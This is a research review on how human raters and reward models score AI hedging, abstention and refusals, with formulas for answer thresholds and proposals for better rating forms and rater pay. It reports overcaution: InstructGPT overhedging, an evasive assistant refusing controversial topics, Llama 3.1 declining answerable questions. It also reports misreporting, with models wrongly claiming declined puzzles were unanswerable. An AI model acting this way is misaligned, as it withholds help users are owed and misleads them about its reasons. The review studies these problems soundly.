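With $\alpha = 1$, the formula removes the direction completely. For example, a hypothetical reward model might use only two numbers, hedging and quality, and score an answer as quality minus hedging. A hedged correct answer at (3, 4) scores 1, which is below the 2 scored by a direct wrong answer at (0, 2). Removing the hedging direction moves the correct answer to (0, 4), where it scores 4 and ranks above the wrong one.

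The correction reduced the bias in all five reward models and left their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. After the correction, each model still scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions where it could distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one, but it now scored hedged answers higher on questions where it couldn't.

Stated confidence was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label each reward model scored highest and whether the model could pick the correct answer. For one model, fully removing the preference for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much lowered it to about zero. For another, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because the preference had carried real information.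 A developer would have to tune the strength of the correction for each reward model.

The same paper gives a reason to be careful with any such correction. Older reward models favored long answers, and developers curated their training data to stop this. Several newer models have the opposite fault and can score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A developer who tried to reward doubt could likewise end up with a reward model that scores it too highly. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with their corrected reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's behavior is still unknown.

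### True answers, false answers and abstentions

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what people think of AI replies that give no answer, not even a hedged one. In February 2026 they recruited 599 American adults online, most of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week. Each person put 18 questions to what looked like a live AI system and rated every reply.

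The questions covered common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow gum or crack your knuckles a lot. The researchers prepared three kinds of reply in advance: a two-sentence true answer, a believable false version of it, and an abstention, which they call a refusal. The refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question", or nearly the same words.

The researchers assigned people to one of five conditions. In one, the system gave nine true and nine false answers and never abstained. In two others, it gave eight of each and abstained twice. In the last two, it gave seven of each and abstained four times. In one condition of each pair, the system also gave a reason for abstaining, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information it found was conflicting.

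People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. In all four conditions with abstentions, they were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with abstentions. They also rated how accurate each answer seemed, giving true answers about 3.9 on average and false ones about 3.1, so they preferred false answers to abstentions despite having some sense of which answers were false.

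When abstentions were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When the system abstained four times, giving a reason raised it from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference too small to rule out chance. Even when the system abstained rarely and gave reasons, satisfaction over all 18 replies averaged 3.21, slightly lower than the 3.38 for a system that never abstained.

These averages can go straight into the formula for the answer threshold, with satisfaction as the reward.

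| Condition | True answer ($c$) | False answer ($w$) | Abstention ($a$) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | −2.3 |
| Two abstentions, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | −1.4 |
| Four abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | −2.5 |
| Four abstentions, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | −2.4 |

Every threshold is below zero, so the model earns the most by always answering. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong earns about 3 points, while abstaining earns at most 1.9. For a threshold of 0.5, an abstention would have to earn halfway between what a false answer and a true answer earn, or about 3.4 points, which is 1.5 more than the best abstentions in the experiment earned.

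All the questions in the experiment had well-established answers, so a good system could have answered every one. People were right to be dissatisfied with a system that couldn't tell them whether tap water is safe to drink. They might be much happier with "I don't know" when nobody can know the answer, such as what the stock market will do next month. The experiment therefore measures the penalty for over-abstention better than the penalty for abstaining when it is right to do so.

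Nahar and colleagues also found that people didn't think a system's answers were more accurate if it sometimes abstained. They take this to mean that users don't see abstention as a sign of caution. But half of the answers were false in every condition, so the systems that abstained were no more accurate when they did answer, and the participants may have noticed this.

Despite this dissatisfaction, people's ratings of the system as a whole did not differ significantly among the five conditions. They gave these ratings after the 18 replies, on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness. But people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher than the others. On average, people also gave 4.1 out of 5 to a statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, and 3.0 to one that they would rather get some answer than none.

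The same people approved of abstention in principle and didn't hold it against the system, but they gave very low marks to the abstentions they received. Training from human feedback normally uses judgments of single replies, which is the measure of the three on which abstention does worst.

### How the reason for a refusal changes the penalty

Votes on real questions show a similar penalty. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labeled replies to separate refusals on ethical grounds from "technical" ones, in which the model said it lacked the ability, context or information to answer. Technical refusals include abstentions as well as replies such as "I cannot access real-time data".

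Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals (the model says it can't help) 16%, and ethical refusals (the model says it won't) 8%. Ordinary replies won fewer than half because voters can declare a tie. Against ordinary replies, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. Users therefore punish both kinds of refusal, but they punish ethical refusals more. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgment on the person who asked.

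These figures don't show how users treat an abstention when the alternative is wrong, because Pasch did not sort the ordinary replies by whether they were true. A vote against "I don't have enough information" was fair if the other model answered correctly, and the 13% figure doesn't separate those losses from losses to a wrong answer.

The penalty was also smaller for ethical refusals when the request was highly sensitive, for instance because it involved something illegal. It was smaller for refusals of all kinds when they were detailed and addressed what the person had asked. This fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that giving a reason helps, at least when abstentions are rare.

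Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested the wording of refusals. They gave 480 people imaginary motives, some innocent and some malicious, for asking a chatbot questions. The chatbot responded in one of five ways: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an offer of safer information, a vague reply with only general information, or a full answer. People liked full answers best, whatever their assigned motive. Their next favorite was the vague reply, which lowered their opinion of the chatbot less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

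The researchers designed the vague reply to look cooperative while leaving out the specifics, without saying that the chatbot was declining. For a factual question, the equivalent would be a paragraph of true generalities that never says "I don't know". If users have the same preference on factual questions, training on their ratings could teach a model to hide its ignorance instead of admitting it. This is a guess, because the study covered only requests that might be harmful, but a developer could test it cheaply.

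Users may also respond to a refusal by leaving, whether or not anyone rates the reply. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked for this in public chat logs from 2023 onward. A model can refuse a prompt once and answer a nearly identical one another time, so whether a particular user is refused is largely a matter of luck. Refusing a risky prompt made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message in 7 of 13 combinations of model and dataset, and had no clear effect in the other 6.

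The largest drop was about 17 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop for the later GPT-4o was about 3 points on one set of conversations. Some of this variation probably comes from the users. People in one group seemed to keep retrying the request that the model had refused, so a further message doesn't always mean the user is satisfied. Still, the results suggest that users punish refusals less consistently through their behavior than through their votes. Similarly, the ratings of whole systems that Nahar and colleagues collected barely changed when abstentions were added.

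### Ratings that rewarded hedging and evasion

Ratings can also push models to hedge too much. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT and one of the first large projects to train a language model with human feedback. The models sometimes hedged too much, even on simple questions with a fairly clear answer. The researchers had told their raters to reward humility about what a model knows. They suspected that the raters had therefore favored hedged replies, and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

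They suspected this but did not test it by training a second model without the instruction. It is plausible, because raters can see a hedge at a glance, but to check whether it is justified they have to find out how likely the answer is to be right. Someone told to reward humility, with many comparisons to get through, may well reward every hedge. Rewarding hedges is also the reverse of what Zhou and colleagues found in their four collections of comparisons, so professional raters have no fixed dislike of hedging.

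Anthropic reported a related problem the same year. Its raters had compared replies to harmful requests and rewarded the evasive ones, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. When raters judge which reply is less harmful, one that says almost nothing is a safe choice. In later comparisons, Anthropic told raters to prefer a thoughtful harmless reply to an evasive one.

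Most of these evasive replies were refusals, so they are weaker evidence about "don't know" than the InstructGPT case. But they show that training on ratings can lead a model to withhold answers, and that raters judging harm may not share users' dislike of refusals.

A similar pattern appears when models replace human raters. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. A developer who switches from human votes to AI judges may therefore get a model that refuses more on ethical grounds, but should not expect AI judges to rate "I don't know" more favorably than humans do.

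Reward models also differ in how they score refusals. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score all five kinds of reply. When the request came with a malicious motive, several of them ranked the flat refusal first, although users disliked it most. When the request looked harmful, two of the reward models ranked the full answer first whatever the motive. Two developers who trained the same language model with different reward models could therefore end up with one chatbot that refuses too often and another that refuses too rarely.

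Some models trained as assistants abstain too often on factual questions. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which the largest Llama 3.1 model had the lowest rate of false answers on the questions it attempted, but declined to answer 57% of the questions it should have answered. Ratings may have caused this, but so may other parts of its training, such as examples written to teach it when to decline. The test can't distinguish between these causes because it measured only the model's behavior.

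### What decides the direction

The instructions probably matter most. A recent legal dataset shows how much a written rule can achieve. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) began with 100 expert questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question, the researchers made some sets of legal passages that contained the answer and some that didn't. Four language models then answered every question from the passages alone, and another model labeled the replies.

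The rule for comparing two replies ranked an attempted answer above an abstention if the passages contained the answer, and below it if they didn't, however convincing the attempt. The resulting 1,220 comparisons did not depend on anyone's preference for confident answers.

Without special training, the models the researchers tried as scorers did only slightly better than chance on a general test in which the right choice depends on the documents supplied. Many favored shorter replies. Training on such comparisons helped, and on the general test it helped most with recognizing when an abstention was right. On the legal test, the best mix of training data raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points. Some of the gain carried over to American law, where accuracy rose 16.2 points on questions about housing statutes.

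Franzone and colleagues could write a clear rule because they had put the answer in or taken it out themselves. With an ordinary chatbot question, nobody knows in advance whether the model has the answer. A rater told to "reward humility" therefore has to guess, and can end up rewarding hedges on easy questions.

Raters view refusals differently depending on the topic. Withholding an answer to a dangerous request can be right, and some raters, judges and reward models treat it that way. Withholding an answer to an ordinary factual question looks like a failure to help. Developers who mix both kinds of data may get a model that declines sensitive questions too often and guesses too often at everything else. The overall refusal rate wouldn't show this, because the two faults partly cancel out.

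It also matters whether raters notice errors. Nahar and colleagues' averages suggest that people prefer a false answer to an abstention even when they doubt it, but the averages may hide a split between participants who believed the answer and those who didn't. Suppose two-thirds believed a given false answer and rated it like a true one, at about 3.8 for satisfaction. For the average to be 3.0, the other third must have given it about 1.4. The accuracy ratings also imply about 1.4 from the people who weren't fooled. In that case, those who spotted the error liked it about as little as an abstention, and less than a rare abstention that came with a reason. If only half the participants were fooled, the other half must have given the false answer about 2.2, and would still have preferred it to an abstention. The published averages can't show which is right, but individual ratings might.

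If the first account is right, better detection would change the sign of the threshold. With 1.9 points for a rare abstention that gives a reason, abstaining would start to earn more than a false answer once about four in five people spotted the errors. But the threshold could not rise very far. Even if everyone spotted every error and gave it the lowest possible rating of 1, it would be

$$p^* = \frac{1.91 - 1}{3.77 - 1} \approx 0.33.$$

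A model trained on these ratings would answer whenever it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. That threshold may suit a trivia game, but it is far too low for questions about drug doses. Users who catch every mistake still want answers, so satisfaction ratings alone can't give a model the caution that such questions need. A developer who wants a higher threshold has to tell raters how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and give them a way to find out which answers are wrong.

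## What raters do when they do not know, and how to ask them

Raters often can't find out which answer is wrong. Someone comparing two replies about a drug dose may have no medical training and only a few minutes. If the form offers only "A is better" and "B is better", the rater will choose one, and the developer will store that choice alongside those of raters who knew the answer.

Eckman and colleagues treat raters as survey respondents, and their four steps of answering a question suggest four reasons a rater may be unable to judge. Raters may not understand what "better" means on the rating form (comprehension). They may lack the facts (retrieval), or have the facts but not compare two long replies in detail (integration). Or they may have concluded that they can't tell, but the form has no option for saying so (mapping). Clearer instructions help mainly with the first problem, and only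 if raters read them. Survey respondents tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they think they already understand the question.

### How a forced choice becomes a preference

Suppose again that raters prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 73% of the time and a correct answer to "I don't know" 88% of the time, which puts the answer threshold at one third. Suppose also that 40% of raters can't tell whether the answer is right, but the form requires them to choose anyway.

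If they flip coins, the share that prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer becomes 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 50%, or 64%. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the lead that a reward model learns when a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer:

$$\text{lead} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When 64% of choices go to "I don't know", its lead over the wrong answer is 0.57 points instead of 1. If the 40% instead always pick the reply that gives an answer, because it sounds more confident, only 44% of choices go to "I don't know". Its lead is then −0.25, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher.

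| | All raters can judge | 40% flip coins | 40% pick the confident reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer | 73% | 64% | 44% |
| Prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" | 88% | 73% | 93% |
| Lead of "I don't know" over a wrong answer | 1.00 | 0.57 | −0.25 |
| Lead of a correct answer over "I don't know" | 2.00 | 0.99 | 2.56 |
| Answer threshold | 0.33 | 0.37 | −0.11 |

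When raters who don't know the answer flip a coin, both leads shrink by roughly half, but the threshold hardly moves because it depends on their ratio. The language model gets a weaker training signal, though still in about the right direction. Raters who pick the confident reply do much more damage. Once about 32% of raters do so, a wrong answer scores as well as an abstention, and above that share the model does best by always answering.

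Raters probably lean less strongly toward confident replies than this. In the public comparisons that Zhou and colleagues counted, plain texts beat hedged ones by only about 55 to 45. If the 40% of raters who can't judge choose the confident reply 60% of the time, the threshold is 0.25.

More comparisons would not correct any of these figures, because they are what a reward model would learn from unlimited data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a related argument about tired or distressed raters. Differences between raters that scatter around a stable preference average out as the data grow, but a bias that many raters share does not. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments, so how often raters share such a bias is an open question. More data doesn't remove the effect of random guesses either, because they pull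 every share toward 50%.

### "Equally good" and "can't tell"

One remedy is to let raters declare a tie, which is sometimes clearly the right judgment. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example of two replies to someone who wants help with a running routine. One asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they want.

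Liu, Ge and Zhu use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a number $\theta$, at least 1, that sets how readily raters declare ties:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + \theta\, e^{r_2}}$$

The formula for preferring $y_2$ is the same with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. For two equally good answers, the probability of a tie is $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$. There are no ties when $\theta=1$, and equally good answers tie 40% of the time when $\theta=7/3$.

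Now take away the tie option, and assume that raters who would have used it choose at random. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model will then learn the lead

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)\,e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta\, e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true lead. The added term always pulls the lead toward zero. With $\theta=7/3$, a true lead of 2 shrinks to 1.76 and a true lead of 1 to 0.85.

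The coin flips in the earlier example shrank the same leads far more, to 0.99 and 0.57. The tie formula makes ties rarer as the lead grows, from 40% for equal answers to 19% when the lead is 2. This assumption is reasonable for raters who can see the difference between the answers, but a layperson comparing a safe dose with a fatal one can't see it, however large it is.

Raters therefore need separate boxes for "about equally good" and "I can't tell". *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) trains a language model on ties, and for those pairs the training brings the two answers' scores as close together as possible. If raters had to record "I can't tell" as a tie, this would teach the model that the safe dose and the fatal one were equally good. Leaving out the "can't tell" replies would return the threshold in the example to one third, provided the raters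 who can't judge are the ones who tick that box.

Liu, Ge and Zhu found that language models trained with ties did better than models trained without them. Human data with ties are scarce, so other AI models labeled the ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu also offer a correction that undoes the shrinkage in existing datasets, but it relies on the assumption that raters split evenly. If raters leaned toward confident replies instead, the correction could enlarge a wrong answer's existing lead.

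Some human datasets record ties. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used MultiPref, in which four raters compared each pair and could call it a tie, and HelpSteer2, in which equal scores count as a tie. They trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models and tested them on pairs that most raters had called ties. The models gave the answer they scored higher a 58% to 67% chance of winning, compared with 67% to 79% on pairs where raters agreed on a winner. A perfect model would give 50% on ties, but any real model will come out somewhat above that because the reported chance is always for the answer it scored higher. The result on ties was closer to 50% when the models were trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's.

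A developer can't identify ignorance by looking for disagreement between raters. In the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, most raters had clear but different preferences. Matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request played a part in over 75% of cases, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

### When labelers could say "don't know"

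*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a "don't know" option with people who label training data. In the study, 1,007 people each labeled 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The researchers used three versions of the form, each with and without "don't know". Eckman, Beck and colleagues describe this design in a conference presentation, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022). Fewer than 3% of labelers chose the option when they had it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

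Eckman and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the option doesn't encourage satisficing in labeling. The result shows that few people will use "don't know" to avoid work on a short task, but not that the others thought hard, since clicking "neither" without reading is just as quick. In one version, answering "yes" to hate speech also let the labeler skip the question about offensive language, so a hasty "yes" saved work too.

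The unchanged distribution of labels adds little information, because if under 3% of labels move to "don't know", no other category can lose more than three percentage points. The order of the questions mattered more. Labelers marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when they were asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when they were asked about it second.

The task also limits how far the result applies to chatbot raters. Anyone can form a view of a tweet by reading it, but a rater often needs outside knowledge to judge a factual answer. In opinion surveys, offering a "don't know" option has a small effect on familiar issues and a large one on obscure subjects. Comparisons of medical or legal answers might well draw many more "don't knows" than the tweets did.

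Another labeling study that Eckman and colleagues describe suggests that such replies would be useful. Labelers marked relationships between things named in a text and could flag a label as uncertain. The trained model also had trouble with the genres in which labelers flagged uncertainty more often.

### Raters who contradict themselves

When a survey has no "don't know" option, researchers can look for nonattitudes as Converse did, by checking whether people give the same answer when asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used two public datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. People rated chatbot replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms.

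The researchers found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of the 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different words.

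In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and the reply were identical. One rater gave a chatbot's standard answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as nonattitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. The classification depends heavily on what was being rated. The researchers counted unstable ratings of greetings as nonattitudes because a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. But a rater who thought the greeting was fine and didn't know what score that deserved would produce the same data. The 25 cases also come only from inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common nonattitudes are among all ratings.

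When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. This figure is the gap between the two groups, although it is described in the paper's abstract as the shift caused by filtering. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, 6.6 points.

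If inconsistent raters are more lenient, their errors won't cancel out, and treating them as random noise will make a model too permissive. But the scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and leniency. A severe rater who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 will rarely give the same prompt two scores 15 points apart, and so will look consistent whether or not they read the prompts. Filtering by consistency would then select severe raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether this filtering improves reward models.

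Raters can also be inconsistent for reasons other than lacking an opinion. Eckman, Beck and colleagues reported in a presentation that labelers in the tweet experiment marked a group of middling tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets and 33% after seeing more hateful ones. The labelers had a view of the tweets, but it depended on what they had just read.

### AI advice makes people less willing to say "don't know"

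Some labeling forms now show raters an AI's suggested label to confirm. In a form that Eckman (2025) reproduces in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, raters see a company's emissions "according to the AI" and mark the figure correct or incorrect. They can mark it correct with one click, but to mark it incorrect they must enter the right number. The form has no option for a rater who can't tell.

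Five experiments with 3,132 people suggest that AI advice could remove most "don't know" answers (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*). Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI system they used nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would be a poor way to get the right answer.

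In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. A replication found 44% and 3%. In the next experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Access to AI therefore led people to miss some questions they would have got right on their own.

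Financial incentives made people slightly more willing to decline. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain by answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Stating this rule once had no clear effect on how often people declined. When the researchers repeated it before every question, people without AI declined 41% of the time instead of 32%, and people with AI 8% instead of 2%. The paid participants with AI were right 16% of the time and wrong 76%, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average, while declining every time would have lost them nothing.

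These participants were not raters, and the AI's advice was much worse than a current chatbot's would usually be. With reliable advice, fewer "don't knows" might mean that people had learned the answer. But the last experiment, in which Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's answer automatically, looks a lot like a rater's job. The share who declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. A rater who compares two chatbot replies also has fluent AI answers on the screen, even if the developer provides no other help. Many raters who would have said they didn't know the answer may feel able to judge once they have read the replies.

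### Asking before, after and how sure

Survey researchers have several ways to find out whether someone has an answer, and a developer could adapt most of them.

Using an opinion filter means asking people whether they have an opinion before asking what it is. Such filters stopped most of the invented opinions about unknown laws. Raters could answer a similar question, "Could you tell a right answer to this from a wrong one without looking it up?", before they see the replies, so that a fluent answer would not influence them. Beck and colleagues put their "don't know" option inside the question, so their experiment did not test filters on raters.

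Respondents who notice that answering "yes" to a filter question leads to more questions learn to say "no", which survey researchers call motivated misreporting. Raters paid by the item would soon learn that "no" is quicker. To prevent this, a "no" could lead to another task of the same length, such as judging which reply is clearer.

A probe asks people who have said "don't know" for their best guess. In surveys, such guesses were no better than chance on political facts but often matched people's votes on nuclear power.

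A developer could find out which is true of raters by asking those who say they don't know to guess on pairs where the right choice is known. If 65% of 200 such guesses are right, they contain information, because coin flips would seldom exceed 57%. The same test would check Liu, Ge and Zhu's assumption that raters who see a tie choose at random when pressed. Whatever the result, the developer should store these guesses separately from ordinary choices, because mixing them would have the same effect as forcing raters to choose.

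Elkjær and Wlezien used a certainty follow-up, which asks people how sure they are of the answer they gave. Similarly, in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), image labelers gave probabilities for what a picture showed instead of a single label. Their top choice matched the standard label about 84% of the time, and one of their top two did so 92% of the time, so forcing them to give a single label would have lost the correct second choices.

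MultiPref's raters also said whether the better reply was slightly or significantly better. This measures how large they thought the difference was, not how confident they were, since a rater can be certain that one reply is slightly better.

A developer who collects certainty has to decide how to use it. If a rater gives reply A a probability $q$ of being better, the reward model could learn from the error

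$$-\,q\ln P - (1-q)\ln(1-P),$$

where $P$ is the model's own probability that raters prefer A. This error is smallest when $P=q$. A rater who answers 50% because they can't tell will therefore pull the two scores together, just as a tie would. The developer could instead give each choice a weight of $|2q-1|$, so that a rater who is 90% sure counts for 0.8 and one who is 50% sure counts for nothing. Then the most overconfident raters would count the most, so the developer would also need items with known answers, to check whether raters who say 90% are right about 90% of the time.

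Asking people how certain they are may also change their answers. In the one film experiment that asked for confidence, 17% of people without AI or payment declined to answer, compared with 32% to 44% in the other four. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged people to guess, perhaps because they could express their doubt in that question instead. They didn't randomize the question, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap, but it suggests that a certainty scale could replace some "don't know" answers instead of adding to them.

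### Checking on effort

Raters who could judge but don't bother need different remedies. Web surveys can detect people who click through too quickly and ask them to slow down. Eckman and colleagues report that such prompts slowed respondents without making them quit, and propose trying them in labeling. Taking longer doesn't guarantee a better answer, and a prompt can't supply knowledge that a rater lacks. They also propose reminders for people who often choose "don't know", which seems risky because an honest rater with a run of specialist questions would get the same reminder as a lazy one, and might start guessing to avoid it.

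Labeling projects already commonly use test items. These are more often items with known labels than the instructed items used in surveys, such as "Choose yellow below". In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared the two types with 90 raters who judged pairs of chatbot replies. Their "golden questions" were ordinary-looking pairs for which a reward model predicted the winner with very high confidence. For each type of test, they compared the accuracy of raters who passed every item with that of raters who failed at least one, using the remaining pairs. The difference was larger for golden questions, probably because raters can recognize an instructed item and concentrate only on that.

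Golden questions have to be clear-cut, so they catch raters who aren't reading, but an attentive rater who knows no medicine will pass them. The questions may also reflect the reward model's faults. If the model favors confident wording, a rater who correctly prefers a hedged answer could fail. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts check the selection.

Developers could add items on which the right response is "I can't tell", much as Bishop asked people about a law that didn't exist. For example, raters could compare two replies that give different birthdays for an invented person. A rater who often picks one of the replies on such items probably also picks without knowing on other items.

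Response times are easy to record, and survey researchers use them to find careless respondents. Some image-labeling datasets include them, according to *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of animal pictures that also records how motivated labelers said they were. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often have timestamps but usually lack data on workload, breaks and time on task, and that rater identities are not reliably available. Without identities, nobody can tell whether 100 quick choices came from one careless rater or from 100 people with an easy pair. Even when the choices are known to come from one rater, quick ones aren't necessarily careless, because a doctor may spot a wrong dose in seconds. Taking no longer on hard pairs than on easy ones is a better sign of carelessness.

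Developers could run Ghafouri and colleagues' tests deliberately by repeating items. Most widely used preference datasets can't support these tests because the same person rarely sees an item twice, but the researchers suggest that repeating a small subset would be enough. Exact repeats can still miss the more harmful kind of ignorance. Suppose 60% of raters can judge and always repeat their choice. If the other 40% flip coins, 80% of all choices will be the same both times. If they always pick the confident reply, all choices will be the same, and the data will look perfect even though 40% of raters can't judge.

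To catch those raters, a developer has to repeat the comparison with a change that shouldn't affect the answer. The developer could show the same two facts but move the confident wording from one reply to the other. Raters who know the subject should mostly stay with the correct fact, while raters who rely on tone will switch. Swapping the left and right positions would likewise expose raters who always choose the first reply.

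### Paying for effort and for honest doubt

Liu, Cai and colleagues also studied how to pay raters. In one of their models, a rater judges properly with probability $\theta_a$ and otherwise flips a coin, so reply A wins with probability

$$\theta_a\, p^* + \frac{1-\theta_a}{2},$$

where $p^*$ is its chance of winning among raters who make an effort. With $\theta_a = 0.6$, this is the coin-flip case from the earlier example. The company can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus to raters who do well enough on the golden questions.

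Adding more golden questions improves such a scheme more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest. If raters' effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging a rater would fall exponentially with the number of questions, $n$. But raters who know the test has become more accurate can reduce their effort until they only just pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the company's loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\ln n}$ at best. At that rate, going from 10 questions to 100 divides the loss by about four and a half. Their experiment with 90 raters compared kinds of test item and did not test this prediction.

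A bonus for correct choices also gives raters a reason to guess, since "I can't tell" never earns it. *Double or Nothing* (2014) describes a payment rule for online workers that removes this incentive. Workers can choose "I'm not sure" on any question, and their bonus depends on the questions with known answers. On those, each correct answer multiplies the bonus by $1/T$, each "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a worker has probability $p$ of being right, answering multiplies the expected bonus by $p/T$. Answering therefore raises the expected bonus when $p>T$, which makes $T$ the answer threshold.

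In the version that gives the paper its name, $T$ is 0.5, and each correct answer doubles the bonus. If a worker is 90%, 60% and 30% sure of three answers, answering the first two and skipping the third multiplies the bonus on average by 2.16 (1.8 × 1.2), while answering all three multiplies it by only 1.30. The paper proves that this is the only rule that makes honesty pay best while giving nothing to workers whose attempted answers are all wrong.

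A rater who compares two replies needs a higher threshold, because even a coin flip is right half the time. With $T=0.5$, the rater would earn the same on average by guessing as by answering "I can't tell." With $T=0.75$, a correct choice multiplies the bonus by 4/3, but a coin flip multiplies it by only 2/3 on average, so "I can't tell" pays better. The film experiments suggest that the form should repeat the rule at every question. The rule also needs questions with known answers, which a developer can supply for drug doses but not for which of two poems is better.

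## Whether a model that abstains lacks the answer

When Sturgis, Allum and Smith asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess, the guesses were no better than chance. Researchers have since given language models versions of this test. The models mostly beat chance on questions they had declined, so in many cases they had some relevant information when they abstained. How much they had is harder to establish, because the estimate depends on what counts as chance and on how the model interpreted the "don't know" option.

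### Asking again without "unknown"

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested three of the smaller commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) on 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave a conclusion and enough premises to determine whether it was true or false, and the model had to decide which. Half the puzzles came from FLD, a computer-generated set whose proofs can take up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language.

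The models answered 79.4% of the puzzles correctly when they could choose only "true" or "false". When the researchers added "unknown" as an option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the puzzles, and the share of correct answers fell to 59.5%. The most extreme case was GPT-5.4-nano, which solved 62% of the FLD puzzles without the "unknown" option but answered "unknown" to 69% of them with it.

Ling and colleagues then gave each model the puzzles it had declined, without the third option. A model guessing at random should be right half the time, and these models were right about 66% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and puzzle set, and only the lowest, GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, was close to chance.

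The researchers also asked the models whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the puzzle or because it was impossible to answer. For 94.6% to 100% of the abstentions, the models answered that the puzzle was impossible, and this was wrong every time.

### Knowledge or hunches

How many of these abstentions hid an answer? Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the puzzles it declined and flips a coin on the rest. Its accuracy when forced to answer is then

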